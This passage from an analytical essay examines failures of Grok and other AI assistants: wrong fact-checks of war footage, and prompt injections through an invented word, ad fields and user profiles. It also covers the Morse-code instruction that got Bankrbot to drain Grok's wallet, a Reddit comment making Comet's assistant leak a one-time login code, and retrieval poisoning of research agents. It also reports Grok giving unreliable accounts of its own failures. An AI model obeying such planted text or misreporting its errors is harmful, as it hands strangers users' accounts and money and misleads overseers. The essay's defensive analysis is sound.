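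Grok told other users that the clip came from Kabul in 2021. Within about a day it was also giving the correct answer, and it described the change as "just updating on verification". On the day of the strike, the journalist Nilo Tabrizy had matched the building to coordinates in Minab.

DW's *Debunking social media claims about the Iran war* (2026) reported that a viral post also made the Peshawar claim. According to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat thought that posts dismissing the footage as propaganda had shaped Grok's answers. That is plausible, but users could instead have taken the Peshawar claim from Grok and spread it. X could show which came first by publishing what Grok retrieved for each answer and when.

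People had spread Grok's mistakes before. In July 2025 Grok wrongly said that a news photograph of a girl seeking food in Gaza showed a Yazidi girl in Syria in 2014, and users repeated this while demanding that X flag the picture as misinformation. The next month it said that a photograph of a malnourished nine-year-old from Gaza City was taken in Yemen in 2018. Critics publicly accused a French lawmaker of disinformation for sharing that picture, which was authentic. In the Minab case, Grok said that footage published by the Spanish news agency EFE came from Kabul. *Iranian citizens protest in Tehran against the bombings* (2026), a column in the Catalan newspaper Ara, complained that Grok's error kept circulating while its correction did not go viral, but it gives no figures.

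On 5 March, Musk encouraged people to use Grok to fact-check any post. Israel struck Tehran two days later, and Grok misidentified a genuine video of fire running along the city's drainage canals after the strikes as a 2017 wildfire in California. Community Notes helped less in this war than they had with the fake airport. Users attached notes to Grok's reply, and Nikita Bier, X's head of product, publicly told the bot to revise its answer in line with the note. Grok replied that it had checked again and repeated that the clip was from California.

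### Where Grok agrees with fact-checkers

The breaking-news cases are a collection of failures because failures gave journalists a reason to write. For a fairer sample, researchers have hired fact-checkers to rate the same posts as Grok. Renault, Mosleh and Rand report in *@Grok Is This True?* that on 100 posts, Grok's public replies agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers queried directly came closer to the human rate. Wack and Warren cite a September 2026 revision with 188 posts, in which the gap had almost disappeared (57.9% for Grok and 59.3% among the fact-checkers).

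Grok agrees with a professional about as often as another professional does. This is a respectable result, but it partly reflects how hard the posts are to rate. It is also a poor guide to how Grok performs in the first hour of a war, when professionals too would have had little evidence and could have declined to give a verdict.

Grok can also tell ordinary readers that a post is accurate, which Community Notes cannot. Of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. X lets contributors write notes confirming that a post is accurate, and they had written 2,981 of them on the questioned posts, but X never shows such notes to ordinary readers. A note therefore could not have told people that the Minab video was genuine, but Grok eventually did. Wack and Warren checked a sample of Grok's verdicts against Perplexity, another search-based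 model, which agreed with 84.2% of the "true" verdicts and 79.8% of the "false" ones. This is weaker support than a human check because two models can make the same mistake, particularly if they read the same pages.

When good sources exist, they help Grok check breaking news. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, traced footage from the school to Minab within hours. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counts how often Grok mentioned Factnameh in its replies: three times on 27 February, 147 times the next day and 560 times by the ceasefire on 8 April, in 17 languages. ASL19 publishes Factnameh, so it has an interest in these counts, and they don't show how many of the replies were correct. ASL19's earlier review, *Countering Misinformation* (2026), recorded Grok wrongly saying that photographs of the Minab victims' graves were taken in Jakarta.

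The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested more directly whether publishing a fact-check changes chatbots' answers. From February 2026 its reporters put a neutral question to Grok, ChatGPT and several of Google's Gemini models just before publishing each fact-check, and asked again afterwards. They found 39 major errors in five months. Grok stopped accepting a fake picture of burning Jewish charity ambulances as real once Full Fact's article was online, and cited the article. It continued to accept a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors do not give an error rate. OpenAI and Google both criticised the reporters' use of developer access instead of the public products as unrepresentative. X did not comment.

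Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* strongly advises against trusting any single Grok judgement about fast-moving news or war footage, but accepts that Grok's assessments may be right more often than wrong across large numbers of posts.

### Whether the answers change beliefs

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States, after preregistering their analysis plan. Fact-checks from a language model made participants' beliefs more accurate, by an amount the researchers describe as comparable to that found in studies of professional fact-checking. Participants' responses split along party lines when they knew a check came from Grok, but not when it was labelled as Perplexity's.

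Telling people that AI was involved in a fact-check does not seem to weaken its effect much. In three online experiments with 3,978 people, Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, presented fact-checks as either human work or AI-assisted. The checks still improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. However, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, found that a model's fact-checks could make people worse at judging headlines.

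These findings can all hold, because a persuasive check is only as useful as it is accurate. Suppose an answer moves a reader's belief by an amount $\delta$ towards its verdict, and the verdict is right with probability $a$. The average movement towards the truth is

$$a\delta - (1-a)\delta = (2a-1)\,\delta$$

If wrong answers persuade readers as well as right ones do, each wrong answer cancels the benefit of a right one. Readers then get 80% of the possible benefit when nine answers in ten are right, and are harmed overall when fewer than half are. About a third of Grok's early answers treated the fake airport video as real damage somewhere. Even if all the others were right, which is a generous assumption, the benefit would fall to about 30%. This calculation leaves out people who look for the answer they want, as does a survey that assigns fact-checks at random.

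### Community Notes that a model writes

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write Community Notes. Their share of notes rated "Helpful" rose from an average of 11% in December to about 18% in early January 2026, according to Indicator's *Grok is this true*.

The vetting is the main difference between such a note and a reply from Grok. Grok's answer goes straight into the thread, while an AI-written note needs the approval of human raters before X displays it. X's scoring method does not simply count votes. In its basic form it models the rating that person $u$ gives to note $n$ as

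$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how generous that rater tends to be. The product $f_u f_n$ captures how far the rater's viewpoint matches the note's, both estimated from past ratings. What remains is $i_n$, the note's appeal across viewpoints, and this has to pass a threshold. A note that only one political camp likes will have a high $f_n$ and a low $i_n$, so it stays hidden.

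Requiring approval from raters on both sides should stop a model's partisan notes more reliably than notes that are simply mistaken. Both sides can approve a reasonable-sounding note that misidentifies a video, especially in the first hours, when raters have no better evidence than the model had. Grok could then pick up the mistake, since it cited the airport note within about a minute after the note appeared.

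The system also depends on people continuing to take part. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected the trend in Community Notes activity from the three months before Grok's public launch and compared it with actual activity in the three months after. Requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. This comparison cannot rule out other causes, and Bobek and colleagues found no sign that posts with more questions to Grok were less likely to get a helpful note. But if users turn from notes to Grok, fewer people will be left to rate the AI writers' notes.

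## Profile text and advertisements that Grok repeated in its own name

People vet AI-written Community Notes but not Grok's replies, so anything Grok copies from its context appears immediately under the name of the platform's own account. In 2025 and 2026, people used this to insert their own words into Grok's answers through a post containing a made-up word, a small field under video advertisements, and the text of user profiles.

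### A made-up word in February 2025

In February 2025 an X user, Fabian Stelzer, posted an instruction for Grok and a word he had invented. Anyone who then used that word in a question to Grok got a haiku praising Glif, an AI product. *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) reproduces one of the poems. Willison notes that Grok 3, then xAI's new model, apparently searched for relevant posts as part of every response, and he calls X one of the most hostile environments he can imagine for prompt injection.

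Grok read the instruction in the body of a public post. The invented word ensured that Grok would find it, because a search for that word would return almost nothing but the posts that contained it. If Stelzer had used a real person's name, the search could also have returned everything else on X about that person, and Grok might have missed his post. The invented word also limited the damage, since nobody would type it by accident.

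A moderator would have had little reason to act. Stelzer wrote the instruction in decorative characters that resemble letters, which Willison at first took for a language such as Thai, and the resulting short poem broke no rule. A filter looking for stock phrases in ordinary spelling would probably have missed the instruction too.

Grok repeated the praise for Glif from Stelzer's advertisement as if it were Grok's own opinion. Only the person asking saw the answer, because users could not tag Grok in public threads until the following month. The demonstration is good evidence that a single post could dictate an answer, but it harmed nobody. xAI does not seem to have announced a fix.

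xAI already knew that profile text could play a part in such attacks. In *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, Willison (2024) reported findings by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who had noticed that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location. An attacker could therefore plant text that targeted particular users, for example by making Grok give a false answer only to people in one country. The system prompt also mixed text that users had written about themselves with the operator's instructions. Rehberger answered many questions about his findings over several weeks, but xAI closed all his reports as "Informational", a label that companies generally use for findings they don't intend to treat as vulnerabilities.

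### Links under video advertisements

X does not allow links in promoted posts, the advertisements it shows to people who don't follow the advertiser. The rule is meant to stop criminals from paying to spread malicious sites. Nati Tal, the head of research at the security company Guardio, described how scammers were getting round it in a thread on X that began on 3 September 2025. ForkLog reproduces the opening post.

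The scammers paid to promote videos, most of which used sexual content as bait. They left the link out of the main text, where X would have blocked it, and put it in a small "From:" field below the video. An account then replied to the advertisement and asked Grok where the video came from. Grok read the field and answered with the full address as a clickable link.

X's checks apparently did not cover that field, and to a moderator the question would have looked like one from a curious viewer. Guardio told The Hacker News for *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025) that it had found hundreds of accounts doing this within a few days, each with hundreds or thousands of similar posts, and that they seemed to post non-stop for several days before X suspended them.

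Grok's reply put a working link where X's rules forbade one, and did so from an account that X treats as trusted. Tal argued that the reply also improved the link's standing with search engines and services that rate the reputation of websites, which is plausible, but he did not publish measurements. The links led through dubious advertising networks to fake CAPTCHA tests and software that steals passwords and other data.

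Tal wrote about advertisements with millions of impressions. Impressions count how often X showed the advertisements, and many of those viewers would never have opened the replies. Nobody has published how many people clicked on Grok's links or lost anything. Guardio sells protection against malicious sites, so it has a reason to make the threat sound large, but screenshots of the replies support its description of the method.

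WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security company ESET, classifies the scam as indirect prompt injection. I don't think this is right, because the "From:" field contained a link but no instruction, and Grok answered the question correctly. A model that ignored all hidden instructions would have given the same reply. Any remedy has to deal with the link, for instance by checking it before Grok posts it.

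What X did about the problem is unclear. Digitpatrox's *Threat actors abuse X's Grok AI to spread malicious links*, a repost of an article by the news site BleepingComputer, reports that Tal had unofficial confirmation that Grok's engineers had received his report. X did not answer BleepingComputer's own questions. ThaiCERT's *Malicious Actors Exploit X's Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links* (2025), a 5 September notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, said that fixes were under way, but X did not confirm this. When a Chicago television station asked X about the scam in December, X replied only that it isn't true, according to Knowles (2025), *Cybercriminals using AI on X to lure users into clicking bad links*. X may have meant that the scam had never worked, or that it no longer did. The station was still warning viewers about it, but gave no example that clearly dated from after September.

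### Users' profiles in August 2026

On 11 August 2026, Grok's account falsely accused Musk of a serious crime and called for his killing. IBTimes UK (2026) reported that the messages spread widely and that users had apparently produced them by asking Grok to repeat text from their profiles. The users had written both statements themselves in their X profile biographies.

A call to kill a named person breaks X's rules wherever it appears, so these biographies, unlike a travel tip, would have given a moderator good reason to remove them. But few people visit the profile of a small account, and X relies partly on users to report abuse. Asking a chatbot to read out a profile is not offensive in itself, so someone who reviewed only the thread would have found nothing wrong until Grok answered.

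Grok's answer moved the words from a page that hardly anyone read into a public conversation, and made them appear to be Grok's own. A screenshot of the reply shows Grok's name and badge, but not the profile it was quoting. The harm came from the accusation and the threat, and from the chance that somebody would think the platform had made them. The reply contained no link to click and no payment for other software to carry out.

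Rehberger's discovery suggests one way the text could have reached Grok. If xAI still puts details of the person asking at the start of the context, Grok could read that person's profile without searching for it. However, the details Rehberger listed were the name, handle and location, not the biography, and xAI could have changed the design in the 20 months since. Grok could equally have looked up the profile when the user asked about it.

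It is also unclear why no filter stopped the reply. After the antisemitic posts of July 2025, the statement on Grok's account said xAI had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it, but that filter may not cover a threat against one man. xAI does not appear to have explained the incident or said what it changed afterwards.

### Grok's explanation of its own failure

When users asked Grok what had happened, it replied that it had suffered a prompt injection. News sites repeated this explanation, and IBTimes UK's headline, *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026), featured it as prominently as a company statement. According to a summary of Futurism's reporting by the Ukrainian site Internetua, Grok also called the accusation a system error and said there was no evidence for it.

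The accusation was baseless, but Grok's explanation is also model output and deserves as little weight as its talk of "woke filters" in July 2025. Grok may have repeated the explanation from posts that already discussed prompt injection, in which case it came from the same users and journalists who later quoted it.

It is doubtful that "indirect prompt injection" is the right term here. It would be if the biography had contained a command that Grok obeyed while doing some other task. If a user wrote a biography and then asked Grok to repeat it, Grok did what the user asked, and no third party's text overrode anything. The published descriptions fit a request to repeat better, but xAI would have to release the context of a few of the replies to settle the question.

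Companies can do better than this. In July 2025 xAI published the three instructions it blamed and said how it had identified them. In November, when Grok was ranking Musk above everyone else, Musk wrote that people had manipulated it. His statement was short and self-interested, but he was in a position to know the facts.

Nine days after the profile incident, some users of Grok's own website began receiving paragraphs of gibberish. According to Internetua's account of a TechCrunch story, xAI did not respond to a request for comment. The Grok account on X again answered in the company's place, and told users that this was a rare, temporary glitch and that a new chat usually cleared it at once. Some users reported that the gibberish continued after several refreshes, so at least part of this advice was wrong for them.

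A Delaware court has had to deal with the same kind of evidence. Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, is suing Google for defamation over false accusations that its chatbots made about him. He alleges that Google's AI admitted to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and to a deliberate political bias. According to the judge's opinion in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), Google replied that the admission was unreliable, because most of the complaint rests on the claim that the AI misstates facts about Starbuck.

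Judge Adams would not throw out the bias theory at that stage, saying it would be premature to "discount the possibility" that Google's AI can review and understand its own programming (Claims Journal, 2026). Her reasoning was procedural. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case early has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, and she had seen no evidence about how the system works. The precision of the figure 2,843,917 doesn't make it more credible, since a chatbot can produce a seven-digit number as easily as a round one. It would need to be checked against Google's usage records.

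### Who is answerable for the reply

Suppose somebody falsely writes in their profile that Ana stole from the bridge repair fund, then gets Grok to repeat it under a post about the bridge. The profile's writer is the obvious person to sue, but the account may be anonymous, and most readers will have seen the accusation only in Grok's reply. Ana would want to know whether she can also hold the company that runs Grok responsible.

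On 6 August 2025, Grok answered a user on X with a list of German institutions that it said depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaign organisation, which denies receiving any public money directly or indirectly. Campact went to court, and the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to stop spreading the statement, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025).

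The court held that it made no difference that an AI had written the reply. It reasoned that users would not discount the reply and, if anything, would trust it more, because Grok described its statements as based on facts. The court also held that xAI was responsible for what appeared on the account because it operated it, and that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it there.

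That reasoning would help Ana, but the decision is a weak precedent because it is a preliminary injunction issued without an oral hearing. The court treated the statement as untrue because xAI had to show that it was true and submitted nothing on the point. The court did not discuss where Grok had found the claim, so it did not have to decide whether quoting a user differs from making something up. xAI could argue that a reader who sees a request to repeat a profile will understand the answer as a quotation. Ana could respond that the profile is not visible in the thread, and that the reply looks like Grok's own statement once someone shares it separately.

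The origin of the text did matter in a later German case. Google's search engine had displayed AI-written summaries linking a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary GeraMond with scams and subscription traps. The two firms said the summaries had mixed in information about unrelated companies. Google argued that it merely displayed other people's information automatically, did not adopt it as its own, and was liable only after being alerted to an obvious violation. It also pointed to bad reviews of the publisher on other websites.

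In LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May, the Munich Regional Court nevertheless attributed the summaries to Google and prohibited most of the disputed claims. The firms said, and Google did not dispute, that autocomplete suggested the search that produced the summaries when someone typed the company's name. The court granted the injunction even though Google said the summary no longer appeared.

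Google also could not rely on the European Union's Digital Services Act to escape the order. The Act protects companies that host other people's content from liability in many circumstances, but the Munich court noted that judges can still order a company to end or prevent an infringement. Ana could probably use the same argument to get Grok's reply taken down. Neither German decision establishes whether xAI would owe her money.

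Google's defence would be somewhat stronger for a reply like Grok's in August, because Grok apparently copied a user's words, while the search summary had combined pages into a new and false claim. This difference could matter more in the United States, where a law known as Section 230 generally stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A company could argue that a sentence copied from a profile is such information. The counterargument is that Grok published the sentence in a new place, under a name that the user could not have used. I find the counterargument more convincing where the reply conceals who wrote the words, but American courts have not settled the point.

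Starbuck's case against Google has not settled whether Section 230 protects companies from liability for what their AI writes. Google asked the Delaware court to dismiss the claim because he had not properly alleged damage, publication to other people, or "actual malice". Judge Adams refused on 24 July 2026, but has not found Google liable. Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion, and accepted for the motion's purposes that an AI's output can be defamatory. Starbuck also says the AI invented both the statements and their supposed sources, so there may be no outside author for Google to blame. In another pending suit, which the law firm Quinn Emanuel describes, LTL LED seeks more than $100 million from Google over a false statement. The company says the AI made the statement up and that it lost customers as a result.

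A public figure such as Musk or Starbuck must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. This standard, called actual malice, is hard to meet. A program's state of mind is difficult to examine at trial, so plaintiffs look to what the company knew. Starbuck says that he alerted Google publicly in December 2023 and that its legal department received two further notices in the summer of 2025, before the statements he is suing over. A person whom Grok defames once, using a profile written that morning, would have no such notices to cite. They might argue that xAI had long known how easily user text could steer Grok, but a general warning is weaker evidence than a notice about a specific false statement. Ana, as a private person, would usually face a lower standard.

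xAI has tried to place responsibility on the people who use Grok. After Grok produced sexualised images of children, Musk said that anyone using it that way would "suffer consequences", and in July 2026 xAI sued a user over such material while others were suing the company, as Masnick and Bode report in *Grok stories*. In the August incident, too, the users who wrote the threat and asked for it to be repeated deserve much of the blame. This does not clear xAI, because the law can hold both the person who makes a false accusation and the one who repeats it responsible.

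None of these rulings concerns a fraudulent link. The scammers who used the "From:" field committed the fraud, but a victim would have trouble finding them because their accounts were disposable. In Europe, a company that hosts other people's content can lose its protection from liability if it learns of illegal material and leaves it online. After Tal's report, X could no longer easily claim ignorance of the method. But a victim might still have to show that X knew about the particular link they clicked, and Grok could post a new one whenever someone asked about another video.

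## Posts that made an assistant act, including the transfer from Grok's crypto wallet

On 4 May 2026, a program called Bankrbot treated one of Grok's public replies as a payment order and sent three billion units of a cryptocurrency from a wallet associated with Grok to a stranger. Unlike the links that Grok posted under video advertisements, the reply took effect without anyone clicking on it.

An *agent* is a model that can take actions, such as opening pages, posting or sending money. When a model only answers questions, a wrong answer has to convince a reader before it does much harm, and the reader can check a second source. Grok's reply led to a transfer without having to convince anyone. Corrections also help less once money has moved. Grok eventually stopped naming Edward Crabtree as the hero of Bondi Beach, but once a wallet has signed a transfer, getting the money back depends on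 the recipient, public pressure or the police, as CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* points out.

A low error rate is less reassuring too. A fact-checker that is wrong once in a hundred answers is very good. Someone trying to rob a wallet can keep posting until one attempt works. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

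$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$, three hundred attempts give a chance of about 95%.

### Why Grok had a wallet

Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing to an AI bot, @bankrbot, on X. On 7 March 2025, a user asked Grok to name a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and the user created it through Bankr. Peaster (2025) reports in *The Bankr $DRB Surge* that the token's total market value reached $38 million within three days. Grok counted as the token's creator, so a share of the fees from each trade went to a wallet that Bankr had opened for Grok's account.

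Later on 7 March, the wallet's first day, a user manipulated Grok into handing over about 4 ETH (ether, the currency of the Ethereum network) of those fees. Peaster describes no other loss. The much larger sums reported that month, more than $500,000 in ForkLog and more than $600,000 in Peaster's article, are fees that the wallet collected.

Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, responded by making Bankr ignore Grok because, he said, Grok was not designed for "responsibly managing its own wallet". The wallet stayed open and kept receiving fees. In mid-March 2025 it was unclear what X would do with the money, and fourteen months later the wallet still held billions of DRB.

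### From a gift to a payment

Bankr automatically opens a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. In a statement reproduced in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the company said that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and that Bankr does not hold the keys, the secret codes used to sign transfers. Base, the network where the transfer took place, states in its documentation that Bankr does store and manage the keys of agents' wallets, though this may refer to a different Bankr product from the one Grok had. Who stored the keys made little difference to the theft, because Bankr's software could get a transfer signed in response to a request from Grok's account.

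According to 0xDeployer, nobody at xAI administered the wallet. Grok wrote the account's replies to strangers, so in practice anyone who could get it to publish a suitable sentence could operate the wallet.

The attacker first sent the wallet a Bankr Club Membership, an NFT (a unique digital token) that worked as a membership card. BeInCrypto reports that it enabled the agent's full transfer functions. Anyone can generally send a token to a cryptocurrency wallet without the owner's consent, so a stranger could expand what the wallet was able to do.

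CryptoSlate treats the membership as only part of the explanation. That view has some support, because Grok's wallet paid out ether on 7 March 2025, before Bankr launched the club. Either Bankr later restricted what non-members could do, or the membership mattered less than the reports suggest.

The attacker then posted a message in Morse code, which would have looked like a puzzle to a moderator. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the attacker allegedly asked Grok to translate the message and relay it to Bankrbot. Grok's public reply translated it into a plain English instruction to send the tokens and included the tag that calls Bankrbot.

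Bankrbot treated the reply as an authorisation because Bankr's customers normally give their orders in posts. In 2025, ForkLog described 0xDeployer buying $300 of DRB by asking the bot for it on X. Relying on the account name works reasonably well when the owner writes the posts, but Grok's account publishes text that other people request.

The block from March 2025 would have made Bankrbot ignore the reply, but 0xDeployer said that Bankr left the block out when it rewrote the agent. The block was meant to keep one model's output from steering another. The same danger exists on Moltbook, a site where agents read and act on each other's posts.

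The public record of the transfer shows how many tokens moved and where they went. The evidence for the earlier steps is weaker because the original message is gone, and CryptoSlate had to reconstruct the exchange from other posts on X. 0xDeployer's admission about the missing block is credible because it puts much of the fault on his own company.

### How much was lost and how much came back

Reports agree that three billion DRB were transferred but differ on their value. CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database gives $200,000. BeInCrypto's figure of about $174,000 is the most useful because it is a single estimate for the time of the transfer. The attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, possibly for less than $174,000, since selling a large holding tends to push the price down.

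0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had come back and that Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. That left roughly $35,000 missing at that day's price, though the attacker may have returned more later.

Some reports called the 20% that wasn't returned an informal "bug bounty", a reward companies pay people for reporting security flaws. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, called the incident theft. It said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. If so, an attacker who stayed anonymous could have kept everything.

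### Where a single check would have stopped it

CryptoSlate proposes controls for each stage of the attack. The table adapts them to what Bankr and others have since disclosed.

| Step | Check | Would it have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The membership arrives | The account's owner must approve new powers | Yes, if the transfer required membership, since nobody at xAI was managing the wallet |
| Grok reads the message | Software decodes the text and screens it for payment orders | Possibly, but it could miss an unfamiliar encoding |
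| Grok replies | Software removes tags that call payment bots | Yes, if Bankrbot acts only when tagged |
| Bankrbot reads the reply | Bankrbot ignores Grok's account | Yes, and Bankr had once had this block |
| Bankr prepares the transfer | A spending limit or a list of approved recipients | Yes, for nearly all of the money |

The spending limit works without anyone having to recognise an attack. In August 2026, Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* listed default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. At that rate, an attacker would need 348 days to take $174,000. The transfer on 4 May went through as a single transaction, so Bankr either introduced these defaults later or did not apply them to Grok's wallet.

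After the theft, Bankr put a stronger block on Grok's account and drew attention to several optional controls. Customers could restrict which internet addresses could use their API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach a service), limit what each key could do, or turn off orders given in replies on X. Only the last would have helped, because the attacker used a public post and didn't need a key. But an owner has to turn that control on, and no one was looking after Grok's wallet, whereas a limit that applies by default protects a wallet even if no one manages it.

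Transfer limits also help when a post contains no hidden command. In February 2026, ForkLog reported that an agent named Lobstar Wilde had sent its entire holding of one cryptocurrency to a user who begged for money on X. By the agent's own account, the intended gift was four dollars, but it sent about a quarter of a million. The plea was an ordinary-looking post, so screening it for commands would not have stopped the transfer. A $500 limit would have kept the overpayment under $500.

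### The confused deputy

Long before language models, computer scientists used the term *confused deputy* for a program that fails in this way, by mistakenly using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* traces the problem to an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and could name a file in which the compiler should save debugging notes. The compiler had permission to write in the directory where it kept statistics, which also held Tymshare's billing records. One customer, who had no permission to change the billing file, named it as the place for the notes, and the compiler used its own permission to write over the records.

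Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler drawing authority from two sources with no way to keep them apart. The customer supplied the file name, but the permission came from the compiler's own licence. In Grok's case, the attacker supplied the amount and the recipient, and the right to spend came from Grok's account. Grok was therefore the confused deputy, even though Bankrbot carried out the payment. Bankrbot received the order from the right account and apparently had no check for whether someone else was behind it.

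Hardy observes that the compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong when the compiler received its extra permission. Similarly, translating Morse code for a stranger was harmless until Bankr linked a wallet to Grok's replies. xAI could have tested Grok's translations thoroughly without finding a fault, because the danger came from another company's product.

Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the file where the notes should go. The customer had no capability for the billing file, so they could not have directed the notes there. A payment bot designed on the same principle would require the person behind a request to supply a right to spend, however the request was worded.

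Language models are harder to fix than compilers because a compiler's programmers can specify which authority it should use for each file, while a model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's text as one sequence. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025, five months before the theft. He advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what the model can do when that happens.

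He recommends that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person, a rule that came out of an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. The stranger who posted the Morse code had no right to spend from Grok's wallet, so under this rule Grok would have had no right to do so when replying. Grok could almost never have made a payment through a public reply, since its public replies nearly always respond to other people's posts. That restriction would have mattered little, because 0xDeployer had decided in March 2025 that Grok should not be handling money.

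### A Reddit comment and a browser assistant

Posts can also misdirect an assistant that the social platform doesn't run. Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can read pages and take actions for the user. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Agentic Browser Security* that a Reddit comment could make this assistant act against its user. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

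In one demonstration, a user opened a Reddit thread and clicked a button to summarise the page. One comment contained instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag, which Reddit users normally use to hide plot details. Without any further action from the user, the assistant followed the instructions. It found the user's email address, obtained a one-time login code from the user's mailbox and posted both in a reply on Reddit, where the attacker could use them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

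The attack worked because Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. Browsers normally prevent one website from reading what the user has open on another, but that protection didn't help because the assistant was acting as the user, who was logged in to both sites. This is another example of a confused deputy, since the person who wrote the comment used the assistant's access to reach a mailbox they couldn't access themselves.

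A Reddit moderator would have had difficulty preventing this. The comment looked like many others while the spoiler tag hid its text, although anyone who uncovered it would have found the instructions odd. Reddit could delete the comment but had no control over what Comet did with it.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity made a first fix two days later. Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be closed, so Brave published its findings a week later. It then found in further tests that Perplexity had still not fully dealt with this kind of attack. Chaikin and Sahib do not describe what Perplexity changed. They recommend that browsers keep the user's request separate from the page, check the model's proposed actions against the request, and ask the user before doing anything sensitive.

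Brave was developing its own assistant, so it had a commercial interest in a rival's weaknesses. Perplexity acknowledged the flaw, which makes the finding more convincing. But the demonstration doesn't show that criminals had used the method, and Chaikin and Sahib report no victims.

Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) disclosed two more flaws that October. One was in Comet and involved screenshots. The other was in Fellou, another AI browser, and a user could trigger it by having the assistant visit a website. Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI had adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

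## One Reddit comment and the answers of research agents

The comment that misdirected Perplexity's browser assistant contained hidden instructions, but a comment can also change an assistant's answer just by recommending something. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested this on research agents, models that run many web searches for one question and then write a report with cited sources. They added a sentence praising an invented product to a single page in the search results. Between 22% and 37% of the reports then named the product, depending on the agent. They ran the tests in simulation and posted nothing online.

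This is retrieval poisoning, which researchers have studied for longer in the laboratory. Wei and colleagues list many experiments in which researchers planted documents in the collection that a model searches. The researchers usually assume that an attacker can write to the collection, which is unrealistic for a company's private files but realistic for Reddit, where anyone with an account can add a comment.

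### Why different searches find the same pages

Zhang and colleagues found that research agents' searches tend to converge on a few pages that the public can add to. An agent splits a question into parts and writes its own search queries, so a person planting text can't know what it will search for, but they can add text to a page it is likely to read. That page may affect the answer even if the agent reads dozens of others.

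The researchers began with 199 topics on which people often want other users' advice and where manipulation could be profitable. They randomly selected 11 groups, containing 176 questions in all, from 4,334 questions about these topics. The groups covered topics such as cancelling Amazon Prime, brunch in Detroit, antivirus software and dating apps for divorced men over 50. The researchers put the questions to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all of which used Google's search results.

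The *recurrence* of a page is the share of a topic's questions for which the agent retrieves it. For a page $u$ and a set of questions $Q$,

$$\rho(u) = \frac{\text{number of questions in } Q \text{ for which the agent retrieves } u}{\text{number of questions in } Q}$$

OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners, which gave the video a recurrence of 1. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that came up for two or more questions. User-generated pages made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved, and more than half of them were on Reddit.

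The overlap varied a good deal by topic. STORM kept returning to 48 user-generated pages when asked about cancelling Comcast's Xfinity internet service, but to only one when asked about weight-loss supplements, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominate those results. The makeup of the groups also helps explain the overlap, since most consist of one question and ten rewordings of it, which ought to return similar pages. The result therefore shows that rewording a question offers little protection, but it is weaker evidence about questions that differ in substance.

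### From a planted sentence to a report

The researchers' software sat between the agent and the search engine. When the results included the chosen page, the software added about 13 words to its snippet, the short extract shown with each link. Otherwise it changed nothing. One planted sentence praised Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant in Austin that does not exist. Co-STORM's report listed it among real restaurants, called it "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit thread.

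Zhang and colleagues counted three events. *Exposure* means the planted text reaches the agent. *Citation* means the report cites the page containing that text, possibly because of something else on the page. *Mention* means the report names the invented product. The exposure rate is the share of runs with an exposure, and the conditional mention rate is the share of exposed runs in which the report names the product.

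No report named an invented product without exposure, so the share of all reports that name it is a simple product:

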